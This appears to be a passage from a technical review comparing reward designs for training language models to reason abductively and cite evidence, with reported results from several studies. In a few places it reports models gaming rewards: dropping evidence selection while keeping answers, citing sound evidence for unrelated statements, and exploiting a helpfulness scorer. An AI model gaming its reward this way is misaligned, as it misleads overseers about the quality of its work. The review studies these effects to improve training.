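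Salimi and colleagues show three traces from different points in training that all reach the right answer to the same question. The first assumes an explanation and accounts for none of the three details, so it receives a reward of 0.33, all for its answer. The last accounts for all three details and reasons from the evidence, so it receives the full reward of 1.

The judge therefore controls two thirds of the reward. A wrong answer with a perfect trace earns 0.67, twice as much as a right answer with a trace that scores zero. HyDRA's weights have a similar effect, since a wrong answer can earn up to 6 of its 10 points.

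The team trained four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They drew 2,400 problems from seven datasets, using 1,920 for training and 480 for validation. In some problems, the model picks the more likely cause of an event or decides whether evidence supports a claim. In others, it supplies a missing fact, or infers a hidden rule from examples and writes it as code. They then tested the models on 3,800 questions from 11 tasks they had kept out of training.

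Salimi and colleagues report that the full reward beat correctness-only training on every task with every model. The average gain was 7.4 points over the original models and 2.7 points over correctness-only training, so most of the improvement came from rewarding right answers. The largest gain was on murder mysteries, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B went from 26.4% to 57.2%, but correctness-only training took it to 56.4%. Some differences are tiny. On medical questions, the full reward helped Qwen3-4B by 0.25 points, or one question in 400. The consistency across 44 comparisons is better evidence than any single comparison.

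The full reward also improved results on four control tasks that don't test abduction, such as keeping track of where an object is in a story. With Qwen3-4B, it raised scores over correctness-only training by an average of 2.8 points on the controls and 1.9 on the other seven tasks. The gains were 4.0 and 3.3 points for the DeepSeek model, and 1.7 and 2.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, the only model that gained less on the controls. The judge's scores may train models to use everything in the question, which helps with many kinds of problem.

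### Which parts of the method mattered

To find out what produced the gains, the team retrained two of the models with parts of the method changed. The table shows the average change from the original model over the 11 tasks, in percentage points.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +5.9 | +3.8 |
| Correctness and coverage | +6.4 | +4.3 |
| Correctness and direction | +6.3 | +3.9 |
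| All three rewards | +8.2 | +7.3 |
| All three, hypothesis-generation problems only | +5.4 | +2.8 |
| All three, hypothesis-selection problems only | +4.5 | +3.1 |
| Correctness only, general reasoning problems | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Imitation of written traces | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Adding either coverage or direction to a correctness-only reward gains half a point or less, but adding both gains 2.2 and 3.5 points on the two models. Salimi and colleagues call the two terms complementary but do not explain why they help so much more when combined. The choice of problems mattered more than either term. Under a correctness-only reward, replacing general reasoning problems with abductive ones raised the average by 6.7 points for one model and 5.5 for the other.

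The last row is relevant to HyDRA's cold start. The imitated traces, like HyDRA's examples, came from a language model that had been given the correct answers. Training only on these traces made both models slightly worse. HyDRA follows its cold start with reinforcement learning, so this result does not show that the cold start does harm, but it suggests that the model has to learn most of the skill during reinforcement learning.

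In GoEmotions, the test task closest to what HyDRA does, models identify the emotions in a Reddit comment. Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.8% before training, 35.5% after correctness-only training and 39.3% with the full reward. But in the retraining experiments, the models did best on this task when they trained only on selecting hypotheses. Qwen3-4B scored 37.8% that way and 34.3% with the full mixture, while the DeepSeek model scored 40.3% and 35.5%. Recognising an emotion from a fixed list may depend more on choosing well than on thinking of candidates. HyDRA has no fixed list, so thinking of candidates could matter more there.

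### More exploration without a reward for it

None of CEDAR-GRPO's rewards depends on how many explanations the model considers in a trace. The team used Gemini 3 Flash, a different judge from the one used in training, to count these explanations and other behaviors in the DeepSeek model's traces on ten of the test tasks. The figures are average counts per trace, except in the last two rows.

| Measure | Original model | Correctness only | CEDAR-GRPO |
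|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring alternative explanations | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| Ruling out a rival for a stated reason | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| Noticing an error and changing course | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Appealing to how common something is | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Words that express uncertainty | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.37 |
| Share of details explained (rewarded) | 33.1% | 39.1% | 52.9% |
| Direction score (rewarded) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

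The first row matters most for rewards like HyDRA's. Training that rewarded only correctness slightly narrowed the range of explanations in a trace, which supports Liu and colleagues' worry that an outcome reward encourages early commitment. But CEDAR-GRPO widened the range without directly rewarding it. The coverage score is one plausible reason, because a model that has to account for every detail will find some that its first idea doesn't explain, and may then look for another idea. If so, developers can get models to consider rival explanations by requiring an explanation to cover more details, without counting the rivals.

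However, the change varied widely between tasks. Much of the average rise came from medical questions, which went from 1.4 instances per trace to 2.8, and from a task on whether new evidence strengthens a conclusion, which went from 1.3 to 2.5. Over the other eight tasks, the average moved only from 1.19 to 1.25. On GoEmotions it fell from 1.1 to 1.0, and the number of rivals ruled out stayed at 0.6. On the murder mysteries, the number of alternatives stayed at 1.5 even though accuracy more than doubled. Wider exploration is therefore not the general cause of the better answers.

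The counts themselves also warrant caution. They are totals per trace, so a longer trace can contain more of every item in the first five rows. Salimi and colleagues also warn of possible circularity, because language models supplied both the training rewards and the measurements. This risk is greatest for coverage and direction, where both judges had almost the same instructions, and lower for alternatives and eliminations, which the training judge did not score. They recommend checks by human readers.

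### Assuming a hypothesis and testing it

In HyDRA's format, the model states its hypotheses first and then compares them with the evidence. The instructions for CEDAR-GRPO's judge call it "a core logical flaw" to assume an explanation and check whether it fits the observations. A trace that followed HyDRA's format could therefore score zero for direction and lose a third of the reward.

The judge's rule guards against fallacies such as "If she were sad, she would cry; she is crying; therefore she is sad." Relief or pride could also make her cry. A model that has already settled on an explanation can usually find or invent a detail that fits it. In one example from the paper, a man gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling, and the model must decide whether he wished on a shooting star or with a penny. After correctness-only training, the model chose the star and made it fit by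 assuming that tall buildings blocked the sky and that he saw the star reflected in the water.

Nevertheless, abduction involves supposing that a hypothesis is true. To use Peirce's schema, a reasoner must tell whether a hypothesis would account for a surprising fact, which requires asking what would follow if the hypothesis were true. The schema avoids the fallacy because it concludes only that there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. Supposing helps most when two explanations fit the obvious evidence equally well. To decide between sadness and disappointed pride, one has to ask what else each would lead the girl to do.

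CEDAR-GRPO's own materials allow for this. The measure of ruling out rivals credits reasoning of the form "if B were true we would see Y, but we do not". The trace that the paper presents as good reasoning has this form: a man wishing on a star would have to look up, but this man is looking into the water. One training task requires the model to add a possible cause to a set of facts and work out whether the phenomenon follows. For that task, the judge gets an extra note on whether the trace reasons from the stated evidence towards assessing the cause, which may soften the rule.

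The experiments do not settle the dispute. Removing the direction score from the full reward lowered average accuracy by 1.8 points for one model and 3.0 for the other, which favours reasoning from the evidence. But no version of the training rewarded a careful comparison that began with hypotheses, so its effect is unknown. On the arguments alone, the judge's rule is too broad. Reasoning from a hypothesis is faulty when it tests one hypothesis only against the evidence that suits it, but HyDRA's format also permits tests that could count against the hypothesis, which avoid this fault.

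### Competing diagnoses, faithful steps and intermediate results

CEDAR-GRPO does not fix the number of hypotheses, while the judge in *MIND* gives credit for weighing competing diagnoses. When the developers removed the judge's reward, diagnostic accuracy fell from 69.0% to 65.3% with one patient simulator and from 59.8% to 56.0% with a second, harder one. This also removed the judge's scores for symptom analysis and choice of next action, so the drop does not show how much the score for competing diagnoses contributed.

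The information given to the judge also made a difference. At every turn, the system in *MIND* builds a structured record of what the patient has said, which diagnoses remain possible and which criteria nobody has checked. In one comparison, the policy always used this record and only the judge's information varied. Accuracy was 67.2% when the judge scored against the raw conversation alone and 68.2% when it also had the record. The gain is small, but it suggests a way to make such scores less subjective, since a judge with the record can check which possible diagnoses a trace has ignored. However, in a sample of 100 turns, two medically trained annotators rated only 77.4% of the record's fields as fully correct.

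Pham and colleagues reward faithfulness, a narrower standard than good judgement. They call a step faithful if the supplied text supports or logically implies each of its claims. In their human-labelled test set, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer, so an outcome reward can reinforce unfaithful steps. That percentage will not hold for reasoning in general, because they chose traces on which automatic judges disagreed.

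They then trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, with and without a reward model that detects unfaithful steps. Training on answers alone lowered the smallest model's faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6, and adding the step reward raised it to 74.6. The score of the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 78.3 to 76.1 with the answer reward alone and rose to 79.1 with both. On questions that combine facts from several passages, the largest model scored 60.2 with the answer reward alone and 63.5 with both. As with CEDAR-GRPO, the evaluation is partly circular, because one of the two models that measured faithfulness had also helped to label the data for the reward model.

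However, a reward for faithfulness could discourage hypotheses. "She may be relieved that a struggle has ended" goes beyond anything in the picture, and Pham and colleagues count such inferences as errors. They found faithfulness ill-defined for questions about hypothetical scenarios, and their filter for such questions removed 65% of one source dataset and 52% of another. To use this reward for abduction, a developer would have to separate the evidence a trace cites from the explanations it proposes, and require only the evidence to be faithful. HyDRA's format already keeps the two in separate fields.

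Li and colleagues show that a rule can check content too, if someone has already worked out the right content. They train models to solve problems that come with an image, and each training problem has a reference solution whose steps an earlier project labelled correct. The policy must give a result at the end of every step. A program compares these results, in order, with those in the reference, and the step score is the share that match. The total reward is

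$$R = 0.10\,r_{\text{fmt}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,r_{\text{right}}\,r_{\text{steps}}\,(1 + 0.15\,r_{\text{cons}})$$

where the last term is 1 if the result of the final step agrees with the answer. This is a gated reward: a correct, consistent solution with three of four steps matching earns about 1.00, while a well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.10 however good its steps are.

Two limits follow from the rule's formula. A valid solution that takes a different route and matches the reference only in the last of its four steps earns 0.57. A solution that gives the correct final result as its only step earns the maximum of 1.21. The score measures how much of what the model wrote matches the reference and, unlike CEDAR-GRPO's coverage score, ignores what the model left out.

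The full training procedure, which combined the step score with supervised training and exercises in spotting errors, raised average accuracy by 3.6 to 4.4 points on three sizes of model. Li and colleagues did not test a version without the step score, so its contribution is unknown. The method also would not carry over easily to the girl on the podium, because her case has no reference reasoning to match. HyDRA's closest substitute is its list of human-checked cues, which can be used to check whether an observation is accurate but not whether an explanation is good.

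### What judges and rules cost, and how they fail

Judges can score any quality that a developer can describe, but they require a lot of computation. CEDAR-GRPO judges each output twice, using separate prompts for coverage and direction. Training one model on 1,920 problems, with four outputs per problem and five passes through the data, therefore takes 76,800 judgements. The policy fitted on a single consumer graphics card, while the judge had 15 to 30 times as many parameters and ran remotely. Li and colleagues avoid this computation by calculating the reward with a program that needs no model, although they did not measure the time saved.

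A smaller, specialised judge can reduce the cost. Pham and colleagues tested how well models find unfaithful steps, using the F1 score on a scale from 0 to 100. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.6 to 71.2 after training on their labelled examples. The best large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81.5. Clear criteria also help. Gemma 4 31B scored 77.5 when the prompt described the possible errors and 68.8 when it asked only whether each step was faithful. Every judge still made many mistakes on difficult cases.

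GRPO can magnify small inconsistencies between judgements. CEDAR-GRPO's judge makes a new list of details for each trace, and the coverage score divides by the length of that list. Suppose four traces all give the right answer, reason in the right direction and explain the same three details. If the judge lists four details for the first trace and six for each of the others, the first scores 0.75 for coverage and the others score 0.5. The total rewards differ by only 0.08, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the first trace an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. The policy would then learn from an arbitrary difference in how the judge divided up the question. A formatting error by the judge has a similar effect, since the score is zero if the program cannot read the output. A fixed rule avoids this by scoring every trace the same way.

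Judges can also be consistently biased. Hua and colleagues found that the model checking their diagnoses favoured vague descriptions that could match many diseases. When the original report for a case supplied a list of plausible but wrong diagnoses, they used it to test for vagueness. If a proposed diagnosis also matches most of the wrong ones, the checker treats it as too vague and the policy loses 0.3 points. The same remedy might work for emotions, where "mixed feelings" fits almost any tearful scene.

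Rules fail in the opposite way, by missing good reasoning that takes an unexpected form, such as a valid alternative solution in mathematics or evidence that the model paraphrases. A developer can find these failures by reading the rule, and can often correct them. Finding a judge's bias requires a sample of traces that people have marked independently. Neither HyDRA nor CEDAR-GRPO has such a sample for the quality of comparisons between hypotheses.

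## The case for rewarding citations that can be checked against documents

Suppose a model is given a dozen press reports about the girl on the podium and asked why she is crying. It answers that she competed with an injury and cites report 4. Anyone can open report 4 and check whether it mentions the injury. If the report is about the winner, the citation is false, even if the reasoning around it sounds sensible. A reference to "H2" can't be false in this way, because H2 is whatever the model wrote a few lines earlier. HyDRA's citation rule can therefore only check whether the reference is present.

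On this view, a citation deserves a reward only when it points to a source outside the model's own text that a checker can open. That excludes HyDRA's evidence-consistency term, which checks citations against the model's own list.

### Answering from retrieved documents

Most of the research concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component, the retriever, picks a small set of documents for each question, and a language model writes its answer from the question and those documents. The documents can supply facts that the model never learned, and the model can cite them. But retrievers also return irrelevant documents, and the model may miss the useful ones or answer from memory.

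An outcome reward scores only the final answer, so it cannot detect when a model reaches the correct answer but cites the wrong evidence. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "3 channels" but cites MrBeast, a YouTuber, when the relevant evidence concerns an Indian channel.

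Guan and colleagues also tested whether finding evidence or reasoning from it limits accuracy more. They used MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require facts from several passages. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered 45.0% of them correctly by itself and 63.0% when a stronger model picked out the evidence. Choosing the best of several reasoning paths did not improve accuracy, because paths that started from the same evidence were nearly identical. The stronger model had seen the correct answers, so a search without them may be unable to reach 63.0%. Still, the result supports rewarding evidence directly, at least for questions that are easy to answer once the model has the right passages.

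The team then trained three models to quote evidence before reasoning. A reward model compared the quotations across each group of outputs and scored them from 1 to 5. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 1.2 to 3.9 points higher than after training on answers alone.

Developers were training models to cite sources well before reasoning traces became common. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web through a text-based browser and collected references, which made its answers easier for human raters to check. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) supported its answers with verbatim quotations and could decline to answer when its confidence was low. Developers trained both models on people's preferences between answers. GopherCite's developers warned that evidence can support a false claim. Most newer methods replace the human raters with judge models or labels prepared in advance.

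### Matching citations to known passages

The simplest reward of this kind uses datasets in which annotators have marked the relevant passages. Each question in MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA comes with 10 or 20 Wikipedia paragraphs. Usually two to four of them contain the necessary facts, and the others are distractors on related topics. To compute the reward, a program only has to compare the passages the model cites with the marked ones.

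Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-RL*, use this rule:

$$r_{\text{cite}} = 5 \cdot \frac{\text{relevant passages cited}}{\text{relevant passages available}} - 2 \cdot \text{wrong citations}$$

Suppose a question has two relevant passages and 18 distractors. A model that cites both relevant passages and one distractor earns 5 − 2 = 3 points. Citing only one relevant passage earns 2.5. Citing all 20 passages earns 5 − 36 = −31, so the model gains nothing by listing everything.

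The penalty also determines how sure a model should be before it cites a passage, and the threshold is higher for questions that need more evidence. If there are two relevant passages, each correct citation adds 2.5 points and each wrong one subtracts 2, so citing a passage raises the expected score when it is more than 44% likely to be relevant. If there are four, each correct citation adds only 1.25 points and the threshold rises to 62%.

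An exactly correct answer earns another 5 points, and a separate term scores format. Because the terms are added, a wrong answer with perfect citations earns as much as a right answer with none.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with these rewards. In their best setup, half of the training questions had almost no distractors and the other half had all of them. On MuSiQue, the F1 score for citations rose from 25.4 to 64.5. The F1 score for answers, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 25.9 to 47.2. Citation scores roughly doubled on the other two datasets.

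The team also trained a version on the format reward alone. It reached 42.2 for citations and about 41 for answers, so roughly 70% of the improvement in answers did not require rewarding correct answers or citations. The citation reward may explain some of the rest, but this version removed the answer and citation rewards together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### Selecting the evidence before reasoning

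ARENA (called TRACE in the later version of its paper) also uses labelled passages, but makes the model choose its evidence first. In *Towards Transparent RAG*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) require each output to list the useful passages, then give an analysis, then the answer. They argue that this order makes the model decide what information it needs before deciding how to use it, and discourages it from picking an answer and finding support afterwards. HyDRA puts its hypotheses first for a similar reason.

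The list of passages earns 1 point if it matches the labels exactly, 0.5 if it contains at least one relevant passage, and nothing otherwise. The correct format and the correct answer earn 1 point each, and an output that earns all three points receives a bonus of 10. A correct, well-formatted answer therefore earns 13 points with exactly the right passages and 2.5 with one passage too many. It would also earn 2.5 if it listed every passage, so the rule does not reward narrowing the list unless the result is exactly right.

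On average over the three datasets, the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave exactly the right answer 56.3% of the time, compared with 35.7% for the original model and 49.5% for a model trained only on format and answers. The relevance score, which measures selection on the same scale of 1, 0.5 and 0, rose from 68.3% to 91.3% on HotpotQA and from 48.4% to 59.5% on MuSiQue. The relevance reward may not account for all of the gain over the answer-trained model, because ARENA also adds the bonus and changes the formula that keeps the policy close to its reference copy.

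A further experiment removed only the bonus. As training on HotpotQA continued, the two scores moved in opposite directions:

| Training step | Exactly correct answers | Correct format | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 58.4% | 99.4% | 86.2% |
| 50 | 58.8% | 95.6% | 81.9% |
| 75 | 58.2% | 91.0% | 29.5% |
| 95 | 60.4% | 86.0% | 13.6% |

The model answered slightly better at the end than at the start, although its list of evidence had become almost worthless. Formatting errors can explain only a small part of this decline in the evidence. Ren and colleagues conclude that the bonus stops the policy from taking shortcuts, and the model reached 62.8% with it. But they do not explain why the policy stopped earning a relevance reward that was still worth as much as a correct answer. The experiment also weakens their claim that the reasoning improves because the model chooses evidence first,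 since the model kept most of its accuracy when it chose evidence badly.

Any reward that matches passage labels can also give credit for a citation that doesn't support the answer. In one of their examples, a question asks for the political party of an official who served under the 42nd governor of Kansas. The answer-trained model gave the governor's party, Democratic, instead of the official's, Republican. The same paragraph mentions both men, so citing it would earn the same credit with either answer. To catch the error, a scorer has to compare the claim with what the paragraph says about each man.

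### Checking each claim against its source

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model for this comparison. DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes long reports. It attaches each citation to a particular claim and snippet of text, so a reader does not have to search a whole web page for the support.

The judge gives every claim two scores:

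- **Recall** measures support. It is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. A claim without a citation gets 1 if it needs none and 0 if it needs one.
- **Precision** is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it is not. A claim without a citation gets 1.

The two scores combine into an F1 score for each claim, and the reward is

$$r_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,r_{\text{exists}}$$

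where the first term uses the average over all claims, and the second is the share of cited snippets that really exist in the model's search results. A short report on the girl with the medal might score as follows:

| Claim | Cited text | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She won silver | A results list that confirms it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She competed with a broken ankle | A report that mentions ankle pain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
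| She missed the gold by a tenth of a second | A description of the stadium | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She plans to retire | None, although the claim needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average F1 is 0.42. All three cited snippets exist, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 = 0.65. The second term is generous, because a report whose citations lead to real snippets still receives 0.4 even if those snippets support none of its claims.

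DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 after supervised training to 65.6 after reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 and recall from 51.6 to 71.6. The citation reward may not explain these gains, because the developers switched it off after the first 650 training steps. The main reward came from a judge that scored each report against criteria specific to the question, some of which another model wrote during training.

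Shao and colleagues tested the citation reward by continuing training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without it. The average score was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. On the literature benchmark, whose overall score includes citation quality, the model scored 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it. A citation reward therefore seems unnecessary once a model cites well and other rewards favour well-supported reports. The test does not show whether the reward helped the model learn to cite well in the first 650 steps.

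### Paying for citations only behind a right answer

DR Tulu's citation reward does not depend on whether the report is right. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents C-GRPO, a method that centers on tying the citation reward to correctness. It trains agents to search the web for answers to puzzle-like questions. Each question has a short correct answer, and the agent must identify several people, places or things to reach it.

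Before training, a language model divides each question into simple statements with blanks. "Where was the silver medallist's coach born?" becomes three statements: A won the silver medal, B coaches A, and B was born in C. The agent gets credit for a statement only if its final response names every person and thing in the statement, the cited pages support the completed statement, and supported statements link it to the answer. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, checks the first two conditions, and a program checks the third. If no cited page supports the claim that B coaches A, the agent also loses credit for finding the medallist, because no supported statement connects her to the answer.

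This last check catches what claim-by-claim scoring misses, which is an agent citing good evidence for true statements about people unrelated to its answer. Zhang and colleagues observed agents learning to do this when they removed the check.

The reward is

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{ans}} + \alpha\,r_{\text{ans}}\,\frac{s}{s_{\max}}$$

where the answer score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, s is the share of checkpoints met, and the denominator is the highest share in the group. The team set α to 0.3. This is a gated reward, like the one in *StructReward*.

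Take a question with ten checkpoints and a group of four outputs. One gives the right answer and meets four checkpoints. Another gives a wrong answer but meets eight, the most in the group. The other two exceed the length limit and earn nothing. The right answer earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 4/8 = 0.85, and the wrong one earns 0. The table compares this with a version that pays the citation score to wrong answers as well:

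| Output | Reward with the gate | Advantage | Reward without the gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 4 of 10 checkpoints | 0.85 | +1.73 | 0.85 | +1.62 |
| Wrong answer, 8 of 10 checkpoints | 0 | −0.58 | 0.30 | +0.04 |
| Over the length limit (two outputs) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.83 |

Without the gate, the update slightly reinforces the wrong answer. The effect is much larger when no output is right. If the first output were also wrong, the output with eight checkpoints would get an advantage of +1.51, whereas with the gate that group would give no signal.

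The experiments show that the gate matters in practice. These are averages that follow from the accuracies reported for a model with 4 billion parameters on four benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 30.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers alone | 28.7% |
| C-GRPO | 36.6% |
| C-GRPO without having to name everyone and everything | 34.3% |
| C-GRPO without the link to the answer | 31.9% |
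| C-GRPO with the citation score also paid to wrong answers | 27.1% |

Rewarding citations even when the answer was wrong gave worse results than not rewarding citations at all. HyDRA and RAG-RL both reward citations this way, but their tasks are easier, so groups with few or no right answers should be less common. Average accuracy was lower when the citation reward's weight, α, was 0.1 (30.8%) or 0.5 (32.4%) than when it was 0.3. The team suggests that a large citation reward distracts the model from finding the answer. These comparisons use the same four benchmarks as the main result, so the advantage of 0.3 may be somewhat smaller on new questions.

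C-GRPO improved a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, by 6.0 points over training on answers alone. Zhang and colleagues also compared versions of this model on questions that all of them solved. The answer-trained agent cited 3.5 pages per question and met 4.0 of about ten checkpoints, fewer than before reinforcement learning, while the C-GRPO agent cited 4.3 pages and met 5.2. These results support the claim that outcome rewards encourage shortcuts, but even the C-GRPO agent lacked a complete chain of evidence for nearly half of the checkpoints.

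The judge appears reliable enough for this purpose. Human reviewers agreed with 97.7% of its decisions about names and 95.1% of its decisions about support, although the sample included only ten search histories. The approach also depends on questions that state all their conditions. Few real questions do, and some, such as "why is she crying?", don't state any.

### Rewarding evidence for what it adds

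A passage can be relevant without helping, and two passages may help only in combination. *MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) therefore rewards changes in the "evidence state", the set of passages the model has collected so far. While it reasons, the model can add a passage, drop one, or link two by explaining how they jointly support an answer.

A separate, frozen model measures how useful the collection is. Let ℓ(E) be the average negative log-probability that this verifier gives to each token of the correct answer when it sees the question and the passages E. A lower number means that the correct answer is easier to predict. The value of the collection is the relative improvement over having no passages:

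$$V(E) = \frac{\ell(\varnothing) - \ell(E)}{\ell(\varnothing)}$$

Imagine two passages, one naming the medallist's coach and the other giving the coach's birthplace. Each is worth 0 alone, and together they are worth 0.6. The rewards for using them are as follows:

- **Adding** a passage earns 60% of the immediate change in value, capped at 0.3, plus 40% of the value that the final collection would lose without it. The passage added first earns 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, although it changed nothing at the time. The other earns 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.42.
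- **Linking** the passages earns 0.6, the extra value that they have only as a pair. Linking two passages that repeat each other earns nothing.
- **Dropping** a passage earns the resulting change in value. If a misleading report had lowered the value by 0.1, removing it would earn 0.1. Dropping a useful passage costs points.

Each reward affects only the tokens of its own action, so a model can learn that it was wrong to add a report and right to remove it later. HyDRA gives a single reward for the whole output, so it cannot score these two actions separately.

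Gao and Marttinen also trained some models with a reward for the answer alone, and others with an added reward for how closely the final collection matched the labelled passages. This is the most direct comparison among these studies of an outcome reward with and without a citation reward. The table shows accuracy on LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents.

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
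|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 32.0% | 38.8% | 43.5% |
| Answers and matching passages | 33.0% | 40.1% | 44.6% |
| Answers and evidence-state rewards | 36.6% | 43.5% | 48.8% |

Rewarding the right passages added only 1.0 to 1.3 points, while rewarding useful changes added another 3.4 to 4.2. In tests on the Qwen2.5 model, removing the reward for adding passages reduced accuracy the most, and removing the reward for dropping them left the most misleading passages in the final collection. Calculating all the rewards from the final collection also gave substantially worse results, which suggests that the timing of the feedback matters as well as its content.

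These rewards do not transfer easily to competing hypotheses. The correct answer determines the value of every passage, so the model loses reward for recording an observation that favours a rival explanation, even though a fair comparison has to include such observations. A model trained this way could learn to collect support for the right answer and leave out evidence against it. The reward also measures how useful the passages are to the verifier, and the policy may have answered without them. Gao and Marttinen warn against assuming that the model's record of its evidence is guaranteed to be a faithful explanation.

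Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) object in *CTRL-RAG* that citation rewards pick up formatting errors and that models can learn to imitate a format without reasoning better. A common version rewards the share of relevant documents whose markers, such as "[doc 3]", appear in the response, so a response that lists every document gets full marks. Their alternative tries to measure how much the policy depends on the documents. It compares the probability the policy gives its own response when all the documents are present with the probability it gives the same response when one relevant document is removed. The reward uses the document whose removal lowers the probability most, and in their combined version a wrong answer gets no reward.

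On a benchmark that tests whether models follow the documents instead of their own knowledge, this reward improved accuracy by more than 3 points in every comparison. However, it still partly has the problem with markers. Tan and colleagues found that document numbers were among the tokens that contributed most to the score. A model is much less likely to write "doc 3" when document 3 is missing, even if the citation has no effect on the answer.

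### Documents, hypotheses and judged steps

Document checks solve only part of the problem for a developer who wants a model to weigh explanations. They can establish that the girl won silver or had an injured ankle, but not whether disappointment explains her tears better than relief does, unless she told a reporter. None of these methods rewards the model for considering a second answer, either. MAVEN comes closest by rewarding the model for discarding misleading evidence.

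These checks are still much stronger than HyDRA's citation term because a model has to find the right source to pass them. A hypothesis reward could use them to verify the evidence cited for each explanation, while a judge assesses how the model compares the explanations. The table compares the methods.

| Reward | What the model cites | What the scorer compares it with | Labels needed | What a perfect score fails to show |
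|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis citation (HyDRA) | Its own hypotheses, by name | The names in the same output | None | That the hypotheses are serious rivals, or that the model weighed them |
| Process supervision | Nothing; the scorer reads the steps | Human labels, a reference solution or a judge's criteria | Step labels, reference steps or written criteria | That the scorer judged correctly, or that the model considered a rival |
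| RAG-RL | Passages that support the answer | Passages marked by annotators | Relevant passages | That a passage supports the claim made from it |
| ARENA | Passages selected before reasoning | Passages marked by annotators | Relevant passages and correct answers | That the later reasoning used the selection |
| DR Tulu | A snippet for each claim | The text of the snippet, as a judge reads it | None | That the source is true, or that the report includes contrary evidence |
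| C-GRPO | Web pages for a chain of statements | The text of the pages, as a judge reads it | Correct answers, plus checkpoints written by a model | That the evidence led to the answer instead of following it |
| MAVEN | Passages in an editable collection | A verifier's probability for the correct answer | Correct answers | That the policy itself relied on the passages |

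## The case for leaving the reasoning text unrewarded

A developer can also score only the answer and let the model write whatever reasoning helps it reach that answer. Researchers give two arguments for this choice. The learning argument is that rewards on reasoning are unnecessary, or make a model worse at finding good answers. The oversight argument is that people can learn about a model from its trace only while training does not push the model to make the trace look good. Both arguments count against HyDRA's citation term, but they rest on different evidence and have conflicting implications for other rewards.

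### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from right answers

The learning argument relies mainly on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI's first experimental model, which was rewarded only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in tags. DeepSeek-AI skipped the cold start because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Without any reward for doing so, the model also wrote longer traces and began to check its work, return to its mistakes and try other approaches.

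The developers measured the change by counting occurrences of ten words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was rare early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

Counting these words is a crude measure. The list includes "but" and "however", and the use of "wait" spiked at about the time the developers doubled the maximum output length, at step 8,200. The counts are also little help in judging whether a model compares rival explanations, which a hypothesis-citation reward is meant to encourage. In the CEDAR-GRPO experiments, training on correctness alone slightly reduced the number of alternatives in a trace. Trying a second approach to a mathematics problem can expose an error in the first, but a model has less reason to reconsider an emotion label.

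DeepSeek-AI's later versions offer some support for its suspicion about human patterns. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read, so the developers prepared thousands of example traces in a conversational style. An intermediate version trained on these followed instructions much better but scored 59.0% on AIME, about 19 points below R1-Zero. The final DeepSeek-R1 reached 79.8% on AIME, but it scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, against R1-Zero's 75.8%. DeepSeek-AI attributes the intermediate version's drop to the small number of examples. The versions differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the conversational style.

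### Why DeepSeek-AI avoided scoring the steps

DeepSeek-AI also tried reward models that score steps, and gives three reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to define where one step of general reasoning ends and the next begins.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people cannot label enough steps by hand.
- The policy learns to exploit a trained scorer, and retraining the scorer costs more computation.

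The developers still thought such models useful for ranking finished outputs. They give no figures to support these objections, and the exploitation they documented involved a different scorer, the reward model for helpfulness. Its scores kept rising while the policy got worse at programming problems. That reward model read only the final summary, so the case shows that trained scorers can be exploited, but not that scoring reasoning is worse than scoring answers.

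HyDRA's citation term avoids the first two difficulties because its format marks the parts of the trace and its rule does not depend on whether they are correct. The worry about exploration remains, because the reward favours traces that compare hypotheses under the same three headings, even for a clip where another way of reasoning would work better.

### Where rewarding answers is not enough

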